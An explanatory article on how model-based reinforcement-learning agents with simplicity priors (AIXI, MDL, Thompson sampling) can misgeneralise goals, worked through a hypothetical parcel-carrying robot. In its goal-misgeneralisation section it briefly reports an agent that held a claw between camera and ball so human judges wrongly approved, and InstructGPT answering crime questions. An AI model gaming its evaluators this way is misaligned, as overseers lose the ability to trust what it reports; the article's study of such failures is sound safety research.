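# How agents that plan with learned world models misgeneralise under simplicity priors

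## How a model-based agent learns, chooses a model and acts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. After each action the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward, and its designers want it to collect as much reward as possible over time. A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts the observation and reward that will follow a given action. The agent uses these predictions to compare plans before it acts.

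Several world models can fit everything the agent has observed so far and still make different predictions about a new situation. More data of the same kind will not distinguish between them, so the agent needs another way to choose. In much of the theory, it prefers simpler models. If this preference selects the wrong model, the agent may plan skilfully and still do something its designers did not want.

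In a hypothetical example, a robot carries parcels along a corridor and gets a reward of 1 whenever it puts one on a certain shelf. Throughout training, a lamp hangs above that shelf. A model that predicts reward for parcels on the shelf therefore fits every training delivery as well as a model that predicts reward for parcels under the lamp. If someone later moves the lamp, the two models will predict reward in different places.

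### One cycle

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes how agents that assume as little as possible about their surroundings learn and act. The agent keeps a history of all its past actions and the observation and reward that followed each. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on this history. The agent draws an action from its policy, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent revises its confidence in its models. It then plans again with the revised models and acts again.

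A world model has much the same form as a policy, seen from the other side. It takes the history and an action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. The agent starts with a whole class of such models and attaches a weight to each, the prior weight before any data and the posterior weight afterwards. Bayes' rule governs the change. If $e$ stands for the observation and reward that have just arrived, the new weight of a model $\nu$ is

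$$w_\nu \leftarrow w_\nu \cdot \frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $\nu(e)$ is the probability that the model gave to $e$, and $\xi(e)$ is the average of the probabilities that all the models gave to it, each counted by its weight. Models that expected what happened gain weight at the expense of models that did not. A model that gave $e$ a probability of zero drops out for good.

If two models gave $e$ the same probability, Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. Ten thousand ordinary deliveries therefore leave the ratio between the weights of the lamp model and the shelf model the same as at the start. Aslanides's thesis *AIXIjs* (2017) gives a clearer example of a hypothesis that an agent cannot rule out, "Emeralds are green, but after next Tuesday, they will become blue", because nothing that anyone sees before Tuesday counts against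 it.

To plan, the agent scores policies by their value. The value of a policy on a given world model is the total discounted future reward the agent should expect if the model is true and it follows the policy. The usual discount multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, for some number $\gamma$ a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as an immediate one, and the next 29 steps carry just over 95 per cent of the total weight. Theorists call a cut-off like this 29-step one the effective horizon.

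An exact planner finds the best policy by working backwards through a tree of possible futures. It uses the model's probabilities to average over the environment's possible responses, and keeps the action with the highest score at each point where the agent moves. The tree grows exponentially with depth, so practical agents search only part of it.

### Description length and the simplicity prior

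A simplicity prior bases each model's prior weight on its description length, the number of bits needed to write the model down in a fixed language. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates description length with strings of 10,000 bits. A string that repeats 0001 2,500 times has a very short description, a one-line program with a loop. The shortest program for a string of fair coin tosses will almost certainly contain the string itself and an instruction to print it. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is its Kolmogorov complexity, usually written $K$. A world model also has a Kolmogorov complexity, because it is a rule that a program can carry out.

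A simplicity prior typically gives a model whose code is $K$ bits long a starting weight of $2^{-K}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no model's code is the beginning of another's, the weights add up to at most one and can serve as probabilities.

Suppose the lamp model takes 200 bits and the shelf model 210, because a bright patch in the camera image is easier to specify than a particular piece of furniture. The lamp model then starts with $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the shelf model, and it keeps that lead throughout training. Then someone moves the lamp, and the robot leaves a parcel under it and gets no reward. If the lamp model gave this outcome a probability of 0.01 and the shelf model 0.99, the lamp model's lead shrinks to about 10 to 1. After a second failure, the shelf model leads by nearly 10 to 1.

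An agent that keeps learning and can tolerate a couple of mistakes quickly overcomes a ten-bit bias. The bias is harmful if the first mistake is serious, or if learning stopped before the lamp moved. It also persists if the agent's plans never lead it to situations where the two models make different predictions.

Minimum description length, or MDL, turns the same preference into a rule for picking a single model. In the two-part version, which Grünwald calls crude MDL, the best hypothesis $H$ for the data $D$ is the one that minimises

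$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The term $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis. The term $L(D \mid H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the data given the hypothesis. It equals $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, so data that the hypothesis made probable take few bits. Curve fitting is the standard illustration. A straight line through scattered points takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to record. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, so all the bits go to describing its coefficients. The total is usually smallest for a polynomial of intermediate degree.

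For an agent, the data are the observations and rewards, and the code takes the actions as given. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, notes that if the length of each model is minus the logarithm of its prior weight, two-part MDL picks the model with the highest posterior weight. In the robot example, ordinary deliveries add the same number of bits to both models' total code lengths, so the lamp model's total stays ten bits shorter. Each failure under the moved lamp adds about 6.6 bits to the lamp model's total and almost none to the shelf model's. One failure is too few to overturn the ten-bit lead, but two are enough, which is the same result as comparing the posterior weights.

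The length of a string's shortest program, $K$, depends on the programming language, but between any two general-purpose languages it differs by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This constant can easily exceed ten bits, and Grünwald points out that with small samples the chosen hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. No program can compute $K$ for every string, so anyone using MDL in practice has to use a more limited code.

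With neural networks the choice of code is even harder to avoid. A two-part code for a network has to round the network's parameters to some precision, and that precision shifts the balance between the two terms (*Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, 2026). *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the prior over a network's weights determines the description length of each setting of the weights, and therefore the inductive bias, meaning which of several equally good fits the objective favours. The same paper proves that some two-part codes match any other up to an additive constant, provided that the underlying class of models can express any computation. It is an empirical question whether ordinary training, which does not explicitly minimise such a code length, also favours short descriptions.

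### Three ways to use the weights

An agent with many weighted models must still choose one action. An averaging agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward across all its models, weighted by their posterior weights. A selecting agent plans only with the model that has the highest posterior weight or the shortest total code. A sampling agent uses Thompson sampling, in which it draws one model at random according to posterior weight, plans with it for an effective horizon and then draws again.

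Authors define a selecting agent in different ways. In *AIXIjs*, the agent takes the simplest model that the data have not strictly contradicted, and keeps it until something happens to which the model gave a probability of zero. This works in a world without chance. But if the agent's camera is even slightly noisy, some wrong models give every possible image a positive probability, and the agent can never discard them. Aslanides and colleagues instead use the two-part sum, with a constant that sets how heavily fit counts against length. The second version is the one that matters for learned models, because they are nearly always probabilistic.

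For pure prediction, selecting one model and averaging over models both work, but at different speeds. Hutter compares them on a list of deterministic models ordered by complexity, with the true one at place $m$. A predictor that selects uses the simplest model that has not yet erred, so it can make up to $m - 1$ errors. Averaging is close to a weighted vote, in which every error removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the $i$-th model has weight proportional to $1/i^2$, this allows roughly $2 \log_2 m$ errors. When the true model is the thousandth on the list, the limits are 999 errors for selecting and about 20 for averaging. More generally, Hutter proves that for any countable class containing the true distribution, the selected model's predictions of the entire future converge to the true ones with probability one, even when the selection never settles on a single model.

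These results assume that the predictor does not affect the sequence it predicts. But an agent partly chooses its own data, so a false belief about a place it never visits will never produce a prediction error. The choice of rule therefore matters most where accurate models recommend different actions.

### AIXI, the idealised case

Theorists often work with an agent that has no practical limits at all. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is an averaging agent whose models are all the computable environments (strictly, a slightly larger class, the lower semicomputable ones) and whose prior is a universal prior, that is, a simplicity prior over the whole of this class. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step $k$ in one line:

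$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \big] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_1 \ldots a_m) \,=\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and each program $q$ is a candidate world. Given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, where $m$ is the last step of the agent's life, $q$ returns a sequence of observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The rightmost sum adds up $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over all programs that return a particular sequence, where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. Since the sequence must begin with the observations and rewards the agent has already received, programs that conflict with the past contribute nothing. The square brackets contain the reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums are a tree search. Working back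 from the last step to the present, the search takes the best action at each step and averages over the observations and rewards that could follow.

AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total future reward, averaged over every program that reproduces its past. A program of length ℓ has weight 2^−ℓ. Stochastic worlds need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic programs.

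An average of world models is also a world model, with the same inputs and outputs, so an agent that averages models can use the same planner as an agent that selects one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI this way, as an agent that plans with a posterior mixture as its world model. It lists the assumptions as a computable environment, the universal prior, and a time horizon or a discount.

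Nobody can build AIXI, which according to Hutter is only limit-computable. This means a program can approach the right action by repeatedly revising its answer, but there is no general way to tell when it has finished. MC-AIXI-CTW, a scaled-down approximation that uses a far narrower class of models, learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pacman without being told the rules.

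*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises a different objection to AIXI. The theory puts the agent outside its environment and makes it larger than the environment, whereas a real agent is a small part of the world it models. A real agent's class of models therefore doesn't include the true world, and several of the theoretical guarantees no longer hold.

Even AIXI, the ideal agent, has limited guarantees. *AIXIjs* reports a theorem that AIXI eventually learns the true value of the policy it is following, and another that in some environments it never reaches the best policy, because at some point it no longer expects further exploration to be worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard but adds that a badly chosen universal prior can prevent it from ever converging to optimal behaviour. AIXI is useful here because it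 has unlimited computation and access to every computable model, so a lack of intelligence cannot explain its failures.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The robot that carries parcels to the moved lamp is competent and is doing the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give this a formal definition. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the reward that the agent appears to pursue in the new situation the behavioural objective. To decide whether an agent is pursuing anything, they compare two explanations of its trajectory $\tau$, the record of what it did and what happened:

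$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\, \eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\, \eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The agent mixture $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ if an agent optimising a reward function $R$ produced it, averaged over reward functions with prior weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$. The device mixture $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is the probability of $\tau$ if a device produced it, meaning a policy $d$ that optimises nothing in particular, averaged over devices with prior weights. Under their Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces there.

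The definition concerns only behaviour and does not require a goal to be written inside the agent. It does not specify what counts as low, which priors to use, or how to compute $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$. One natural way to compute that term is to train a new agent on every candidate reward function and observe its behaviour, but the paper calls this intractable. The paper computes the mixtures only in a small gridworld. Its larger experiments rely on judgement by eye and follow-up tests, as with the agent that learned to fetch a coin from the end of a level and later ran to the end when the coin was elsewhere.

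Two other failures look similar. In a capability failure, the agent is incompetent in the new situation; for example, the robot drives into a wall. In reward misspecification, the designers reward the wrong behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites an agent that was supposed to learn from human approval to grasp a ball with a claw. It held the claw between the camera and the ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball, and the human judges approved, giving it high reward for bad behaviour. The robot under the lamp has a correct reward function and acts skilfully, but gets low reward.

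To test for goal misgeneralisation, we ask what the training reward would have been in the new situation, but sometimes nobody knows. When InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions about how to commit crimes, Shah and colleagues conjectured that this was goal misgeneralisation. Ngo and colleagues cite the example as speculative. To settle the question, we would need to know how the human raters would have scored those answers.

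Ngo and colleagues illustrate the practical side of this distinction with a planner that has two learned parts. A transition model $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ predicts the next state of the world from the last state and action. A reward model $p(r_t \mid s_t)$ predicts the reward in a given state. PlaNet, which Hafner and colleagues built in 2018, works in roughly this way. It generates many candidate sequences of actions, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards along the way, and refines the best candidates.

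Improving such a planner's transition model will probably make capability failures rarer. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong outcome. Suppose the robot's reward model has learned to reward leaving parcels under the lamp, and the lamp now hangs at the far end of the corridor. With a crude transition model, the robot might leave half its parcels under the lamp, drop most of the rest on the floor and get one in ten onto the shelf by luck. With an accurate one, it might leave 95 in 100 under the lamp and one on the shelf, reducing its true reward by nine tenths.

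This argument rests on a thought experiment, and Ngo and colleagues say only that the improvement could do harm. But there is reason to expect the transition model to improve faster than the reward model. Every step the robot takes in the corridor, rewarded or not, is evidence about how things move, but none of those steps helps to tell the lamp from the shelf. More training in the same corridor therefore improves the transition model without correcting the error in the reward model.

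Four kinds of evidence help show how far this carries over to real systems. Theorems about AIXI and its relatives are exact, but they describe agents that nobody can run. Experiments on trained agents show the behaviour itself under controlled conditions. However, the agents in the main experiments of Langosco and colleagues learned a policy directly from pixels, without a separate world model to plan with, so the results apply to planners only by analogy. Measurements of large networks can test one premise of the argument, that training favours simple solutions, but they don't show what an agent would do with those solutions. Incidents involving deployed systems are the closest to what people worry about, but they are also the hardest to diagnose, because an outside observer can seldom say what reward the system would have received.

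## What averaging, selecting and sampling do when accurate models disagree

Experience does not change the relative weights of models that predict it equally well, but those models may disagree about a new situation. An averaging agent, a selecting agent and a sampling agent can then choose different actions even if they share the same weights.

### Why a long history can leave the ratio unchanged

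Bayes' rule for a single observation extends to a whole history $h$:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

Here $\nu(h)$ and $\xi(h)$ are the probabilities that model $\nu$ and the mixture of all the models gave to the whole history, taking the actions as given. If we write this equation for a model $A$, write it again for a model $B$, and divide one by the other, $\xi(h)$ cancels:

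$$\frac{w(A \mid h)}{w(B \mid h)} = \frac{w(A)}{w(B)} \cdot \frac{A(h)}{B(h)}$$

When the two models gave the history equal probability, the last fraction is 1, so the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio however long the history is. The agent's policy does not affect the posterior ratio, because including the probability that the agent would choose those actions would multiply both models' probabilities by the same factor.

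The models must fit the data equally well, or very nearly. Suppose model $B$ gives each ordinary observation a probability 0.1 per cent higher than model $A$ does. Model $B$ then gains about 0.0014 bits a step, enough to cancel a ten-bit lead in roughly 7,000 steps. The disagreements that survive long training are about situations the training data never cover, such as what happens in a corridor the robot has never entered.

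Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives an extreme construction that relies on this fact. It takes the mixture of all the agent's models and builds a twin in which every model makes its usual predictions until the agent departs from one fixed policy, and predicts zero reward for ever after that. The original mixture gets prior weight $\varepsilon$ and the twin gets $1-\varepsilon$. These weights don't change while the agent follows the fixed policy, because the mixture and its twin make the same predictions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an averaging agent values any departure at no more than $\varepsilon$. It therefore keeps to the fixed policy as long as it expects that policy to yield more than $\varepsilon$, even if a much better policy exists. Nobody would choose such a lopsided prior on purpose, but how lopsided a simplicity prior is depends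 on the language used to measure description length.

### What the convergence theorems cover

This is consistent with the theorems showing that Bayesian predictions converge to the truth, because those theorems apply to predictions about the policy the agent follows. Once a policy is fixed, each world model gives a probability to every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. An outside observer who knew the policy could then treat the agent's whole life as one long sequence to predict. If the true world is among the models, a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962 guarantees that the observer's predictions of the rest of the sequence approach the true probabilities. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) uses this argument to show that a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own policy approach the truth with probability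 one.

This is why AIXI eventually learns the true value of its own policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves the same for the value assigned by the single model with the shortest total code, so agents that select one model also have this guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the policy the agent follows, so it holds whatever the surviving models predict about places the robot never visits. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) make a similar point in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* about agents that do learn to act well. These agents' posterior weight concentrates on environments they cannot distinguish from the true one, and generally not on the true one alone.

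An agent with the right data can learn about actions outside its habits, so Bayes' rule itself is not the problem. Knowledge-seeking agents, which are rewarded for gaining information, learn the value of such actions. An agent called BayesExp seeks information for one effective horizon whenever it expects to gain more than a threshold amount, which shrinks over time. Otherwise it behaves as an averaging agent. The missing data can also come from another policy. Leike's thesis restates a theorem of Hutter's that an averaging agent learns to act optimally on a history generated by a sufficiently exploratory policy.

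### Three models and one untried action

The parcel-carrying robot from earlier makes 10 deliveries a shift to its usual shelf, which has a lamp above it, and gets a reward of 10. Another lamp hangs closer to the parcels, in a side corridor that the robot has never entered, and the robot could make 12 deliveries a shift there. Three models fit every past shift equally well. Model A predicts reward for parcels under any lamp. Model B predicts reward only for parcels on the usual shelf. Model C is a longer variant of Model A.

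| Model | Length (bits) | Relative weight | Posterior weight | Reward per shift, usual shelf | Reward per shift, side corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 128 | 0.795 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 102 | 32 | 0.199 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 107 | 1 | 0.006 | 10 | 12 |

Model A is seven bits shorter than model C, so it has $2^7 = 128$ times C's weight. Model B is five bits shorter than C, so it has $2^5 = 32$ times C's weight. If C has a weight of 1, the weights add up to 161. We assume for now that the robot has only one shift left, so it cannot use anything it learns.

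The selecting agent plans with model A alone. It compares 12 with 10 and goes to the side corridor. The averaging agent computes

$$\frac{128 \times 12 + 32 \times 0 + 1 \times 12}{161} \approx 9.6$$

and stays, because 9.6 is less than 10. The sampling agent goes if it draws model A or model C, which happens with probability 129/161, or about 0.80.

If model B is true, the selecting agent shows goal misgeneralisation. It navigates an unfamiliar corridor and puts 12 parcels under the lamp, but earns nothing. The sampling agent does the same four times out of five. The averaging agent also considers model A by far the most likely, but it avoids the mistake. It stays because the possible loss is large compared with the possible gain. If model B had predicted a reward of 2 in the side corridor instead of 0, the average would have been just over 10 and the averaging agent would have gone there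 too.

Its reliance on the size of the stakes can also lead the averaging agent into the corridor. Suppose model C predicts a reward of 100 there. The average becomes

$$\frac{128 \times 12 + 32 \times 0 + 1 \times 100}{161} \approx 10.16$$

and the agent goes, because of a model to which it gives a weight of 0.6 per cent. Any prediction above 74 from model C would be enough. The selecting agent ignores the change, since it plans with model A. The sampling agent's probability of going stays at 0.80, because it depends on which action each drawn model favours and not on how large the predicted reward is.

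Limiting rewards reduces the influence of such unlikely models. Theorists usually scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a model with posterior weight $w$ can change a policy's value by at most $w$. If every model capped the robot's reward at 12 a shift, model C could add at most 12/161, or about 0.07, to the average. But the cap limits each model separately, and the effects of many unlikely models that make the same prediction can still add up.

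Small differences in length matter most to the selecting agent. If model B takes 100 bits and model A takes 102, instead of the other way round, the selecting agent switches from always going to always staying. The sampling agent's probability of going drops from 0.80 to 0.20. The averaging agent's estimate for the side corridor drops from 9.6 to about 2.5, but that agent stays in both cases.

### When data correct a simple model

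The robot's ordinary work will not separate these models, but an exception to a simple rule can separate them quickly. Suppose a simple model predicts reward for every parcel under a lamp, and assigns a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that any delivery goes unrewarded. A fuller model adds a 20-bit clause that predicts no reward when someone has moved the lamp, and otherwise makes exactly the same predictions.

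Under the two-part code, ordinary deliveries again cost both models the same. When the robot leaves a parcel under a moved lamp and gets nothing, the simple model needs 10 bits to record the outcome, because it gave that outcome a probability of $2^{-10}$. The fuller model needs almost none. After $n$ such exceptions, the simple model's total exceeds the fuller model's by

$$10n - 20 \text{ bits}$$

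With no exceptions, the simple model leads by 20 bits, which gives it about a million times the posterior weight of the fuller model. One exception cuts this ratio to about a thousand to one, a second makes the models equal, and a third puts the fuller model ahead by a thousand to one. In general, if each exception reduces the simple model's lead by $c$ bits, a fuller model with an extra clause of $k$ bits draws level after about $k/c$ exceptions.

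The result therefore depends on whether the exceptions appear in training. If they occur once in 10,000 deliveries and training lasts 10,000 deliveries, training has a 37 per cent chance of containing no exception and the same chance of containing exactly one. The simple model is still ahead at the end in both cases, which together make up nearly three-quarters of training runs.

The three agents respond to this evidence at slightly different points. After one exception, the selecting agent still plans entirely with the simple model, and the other two give the fuller model a weight of about 0.1 per cent. After two exceptions, the averaging agent weights both models equally and the sampling agent uses each half the time. After three, all three agents rely almost entirely on the fuller model. The choice of rule matters little here except near the tie, or when one model predicts something so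 extreme that even a tiny weight affects the average.

An agent that selects one model can stay close to a tie between models for a long time, and its choice may never settle. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a computational burden for a predictor, which must keep switching models. An agent may face a further problem, because each switch can change its predictions about actions it has never tried.

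### Trials the agent can undo, and trials it cannot

Someone else created the exception in the moved lamp example, but the robot has to go into the side corridor to look for one. Whether it should go depends mainly on whether it can come back.

Suppose it can, and that it has $n$ shifts left. It can spend the first in the side corridor, stay if the reward is 12, and go back to the usual shelf if the reward is 0. If model A or model C is true, it gains 2 on every shift. If model B is true, it loses 10 once. Ignoring the discount, the averaging agent expects a trial to gain it

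$$\frac{129 \times 2n - 32 \times 10}{161}$$

compared with staying at the usual shelf. For one shift this is a loss of about 0.4, as before. For two shifts it is already a gain of about 1.2. The averaging agent therefore explores as soon as it has a second shift in which to use what it learns. With ten shifts it expects about 11.4 a shift, close to the 11.6 it would expect if someone told it in advance which model was true.

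One visit also settles the disagreement between models A and B. A reward of 0 eliminates models A and C, and a reward of 12 eliminates model B. If the selecting agent, which went without hesitation, was wrong, it loses one shift and then corrects itself. When trials are reversible, an agent that mistakenly prefers a short model can learn from the mistake with limited loss.

The selecting agent is worse off when its model underestimates the side corridor. If model B again has the 100 bits, the averaging agent now tries the corridor only when it has enough shifts left, 20 in this case, to make a trial worth the expected loss. The sampling agent draws model A or model C about once in five draws, so it soon tries the corridor too. The selecting agent never does, however many shifts it has left, because it plans as if model B were certain and so has no reason to accept a loss to gain information.

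Now suppose a door locks behind the robot when it enters the side corridor, so it can never return to the shelf. The three models then predict 12, 0 and 12 for every remaining shift. With the original lengths, the averaging agent expects 9.6 a shift inside and 10 outside. Adding more shifts no longer changes this comparison, so the agent stays outside. The selecting agent enters on the first shift.

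The sampling agent's 20 per cent chance of staying out offers very little protection. While the robot remains outside, its data do not distinguish between the models, so every new draw has the same 80 per cent chance of sending it in. The chance that it is still outside after three draws is 0.8 per cent. Even if only model C recommended entering, at 0.6 per cent a draw, the robot would have about a 96 per cent chance of entering within 500 draws. An irreversible action that is unlikely on any one draw becomes almost certain with repeated sampling, unless other evidence eliminates the model that recommends it.

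In some worlds no rule can help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes two worlds that differ only in the effect of the first action. In one, action $\alpha$ leads to a reward of 0 for ever and action $\beta$ to a reward of 1 for ever. In the other, the effects are swapped. The agent must choose using only its prior, before any data can correct it. Whichever action it chooses, in one of the worlds its regret (the reward it forgoes compared with the best-informed policy) grows by 1 at every step.

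### The case for each rule and its typical failure

#### Selecting

A selecting agent is the easiest to build, because it needs to plan with only one model. An agent whose world model is a single trained network is much like a selecting agent, whether or not its training favoured short descriptions. Selection also lets the agent search models in order, starting with the simplest.

Aslanides and colleagues tested this in small mazes. In their standard maze of 10 by 10 tiles, one tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The agent loses 1 for moving over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. It knows the layout but not which tile has the dispenser. In a version where the dispenser always gives the reward, the selecting agent clearly beat an averaging agent.

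The result is limited evidence about the two rules because the agents had different priors. Every candidate world had almost the same source code, so Aslanides and colleagues ranked the worlds by the dispenser's position in a list of tiles that starts at the agent's corner. The selecting agent therefore checked nearby tiles first, while the averaging agent began with equal weights and often went deep into the maze before searching nearby tiles. The mazes also contained no traps, so a wrong guess only delayed the agent.

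A selecting agent typically fails through false certainty, in one of two ways. If the chosen model overrates an untried action, the agent takes it, whatever the other models predict. If the model underrates the action, the agent never tests it. Designers can fix the second failure by adding exploration from outside the model. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, in deterministic worlds, a selecting agent with bursts of random walking comes close to optimal behaviour on average over time. The random walks do not prevent the first failure, and they can lead the agent into a trap that it would have avoided by following its model.

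#### Averaging

The averaging agent has the strongest claim to be rational by its own standards, because no other policy has a higher expected reward under the weights it gives the models. It avoids an action when a plausible model predicts a large loss, and it gives up some reward to get information when it expects the information to bring a larger gain, as it did when the door stayed open.

This optimality is relative to the prior, and the agent may, like AIXI, stop exploring too early. Laurent Orseau, who proved this, calls it the "good enough effect". The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* uses a world with two actions. One action gives a reward of 1/2 every time. The other sends the agent down a long path without reward, which is longer the later the agent sets out. Suppose the agent never stopped exploring this path. The true value of its plan would be closer to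 zero each time it set out, and by the convergence theorem its estimate of that value would approach zero too. But the agent always gives some weight to the true world, in which it could collect 1/2 at every step, so its estimate of the best available value cannot fall below half of that weight. These two requirements conflict, so the agent must stop exploring at some point.

If the world then changes so that the neglected action becomes the better one, the agent does not find out. The theorem gives an environment in which the agent's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, eventually stays exactly 1/2 below the best possible. The averaging agents in the maze experiments also stopped exploring early, after about 150 steps. In one larger maze, an agent settled at a poor dispenser in the lower part and never found a better one near the top.

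How soon an averaging agent stops exploring also depends on which worlds its class of models contains. When every model in the experiments had exactly one dispenser, finding it removed all doubt, so the agent stayed there. When the models allowed for several dispensers, the agent sometimes left one it had found to look for a better one, and explored much more of the maze.

An averaging agent can be too cautious, as when a locked door or a heavily weighted threat keeps it away from a better option, or not cautious enough, as when an unlikely model predicts an enormous reward. In both cases the agent calculates the average correctly, and the error is in the weights or the predictions.

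#### Sampling

A sampling agent keeps testing models that have too little weight to change an averaging agent's decisions. Leike and colleagues prove that the sampling agent's expected shortfall from the best policy tends to zero in any world that its class of models contains, a guarantee that an averaging agent lacks.

They explain the result by sorting the models the agent might draw into three groups. Some lead to nearly optimal behaviour, so drawing them does no harm. Some overrate what the agent can earn, and these lose weight when the agent follows their plans and earns less than predicted. The rest underrate what it can earn. The agent may learn nothing from following their plans, because the world can then behave just as they predict. These models lose weight when the agent draws a better model and earns more than they predict. Such draws keep happening because the true model always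 keeps some weight.

The guarantee allows infinitely many mistakes, provided that they become rarer. It also gives no rate, so the improvement may be extremely slow. Leike and colleagues give an example in which sampling is a poor way to search. An agent faces $n+1$ levers. The first always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, slightly less than 1. One of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With 100 unknown levers, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and a discount of 0.99, the averaging agent keeps pulling the first lever and gives up a total reward of 0.5 over 100 pulls. The sampling agent draws a model in which a particular unknown lever gives 1, pulls that lever, usually gets nothing, and draws again. On average it tries about half the unknown levers and gives up a total reward of about 50.

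Similarly, in the maze experiments, each model that the agent drew placed the dispenser on one particular tile, so the agent went there and waited. Aslanides and colleagues found that sampling usually did worse than averaging, partly because their planner looked only six steps ahead and could not use a model with a more distant dispenser. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time per action and a planning horizon of ten steps, since planning with one model takes less computation than planning with a mixture.

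The failure behind the locked door is more serious. Leike and colleagues also prove that a sampling agent's average regret per step tends to zero, but only if the world is recoverable. In a recoverable world, an agent that switches to the best policy after any run of mistakes regains nearly all the lost value, and the remaining loss shrinks to zero over time. Under the usual discount of $\gamma^k$, the agent always looks the same distance ahead, so the world would have to allow faster and faster recovery. Even a world where the agent can always find its way back from its mistakes may not qualify.

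The other theorem, on the shortfall from the best policy, does not require recovery, but it guarantees little about safety. Once an agent has fallen into a trap where no action earns any reward, every action is optimal and the shortfall is zero. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with this kind of guarantee must explore all the traps, because any of them might contain something valuable. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a general form of the result, that any agent that is to learn the best policy in every possible world must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those from which it cannot recover. AIXI is exempt because its exploration may stop early, but whether it avoids the traps or heads for them depends on its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen propose an agent that is pessimistic about anything new and leaves exploration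 to mentors.

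## How the choice of simplicity prior changes behaviour

An agent with a simplicity prior judges how simple a model is by the length of its description in some language, which the agent's designers have to choose. An unlucky choice causes a predictor to make a limited number of extra mistakes, but an agent that chooses its own actions may never recover from it.

### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how far two languages can disagree about length. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every object $x$,

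$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

The proof uses a translator that lets $U$ run programs written for $V$, which exists because $U$ can run any program. The translator followed by $V$'s shortest program for $x$ is a program for $x$ on $U$, so $K_U(x)$ exceeds $K_V(x)$ by at most the length of the translator. A second translator, which lets $V$ run programs written for $U$, gives the bound in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer translator.

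Switching the programming language used to measure description length can change a model's length by up to a constant number of bits, $c$. This constant matters in a simplicity prior because length is an exponent there, though it hardly matters when comparing strings of a million bits. A change of $c$ bits multiplies or divides a model's prior weight by $2^c$. The lengths of two models can change in opposite directions, so the ratio between their weights can change by a factor of up to $2^{2c}$. The constant can be large, since a translator between two everyday programming languages can easily take thousands of bits.

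A pure predictor recovers from a poor choice of the language used to measure simplicity. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that a predictor with a universal prior makes at most about $K$ mistakes on a computable sequence of bits, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence. Changing the language raises $K$ by at most a constant, so it adds only a fixed number of mistakes to this bound. But if $K$ is greater than $m$, the predictor could still be wrong at each of the first $m$ steps.

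Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses the familiar complaints that universal priors depend on the choice of machine and that no program can compute them. The usual reply to the first is that different universal priors converge as data accumulate, and the usual reply to the second is that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these replies are in tension. One reason they might be is that a proof that the exact priors converge does not show that their approximations do. For an agent, the first reply is weak even by itself, because convergence needs data about the situations where the priors disagree, and the agent may never collect any.

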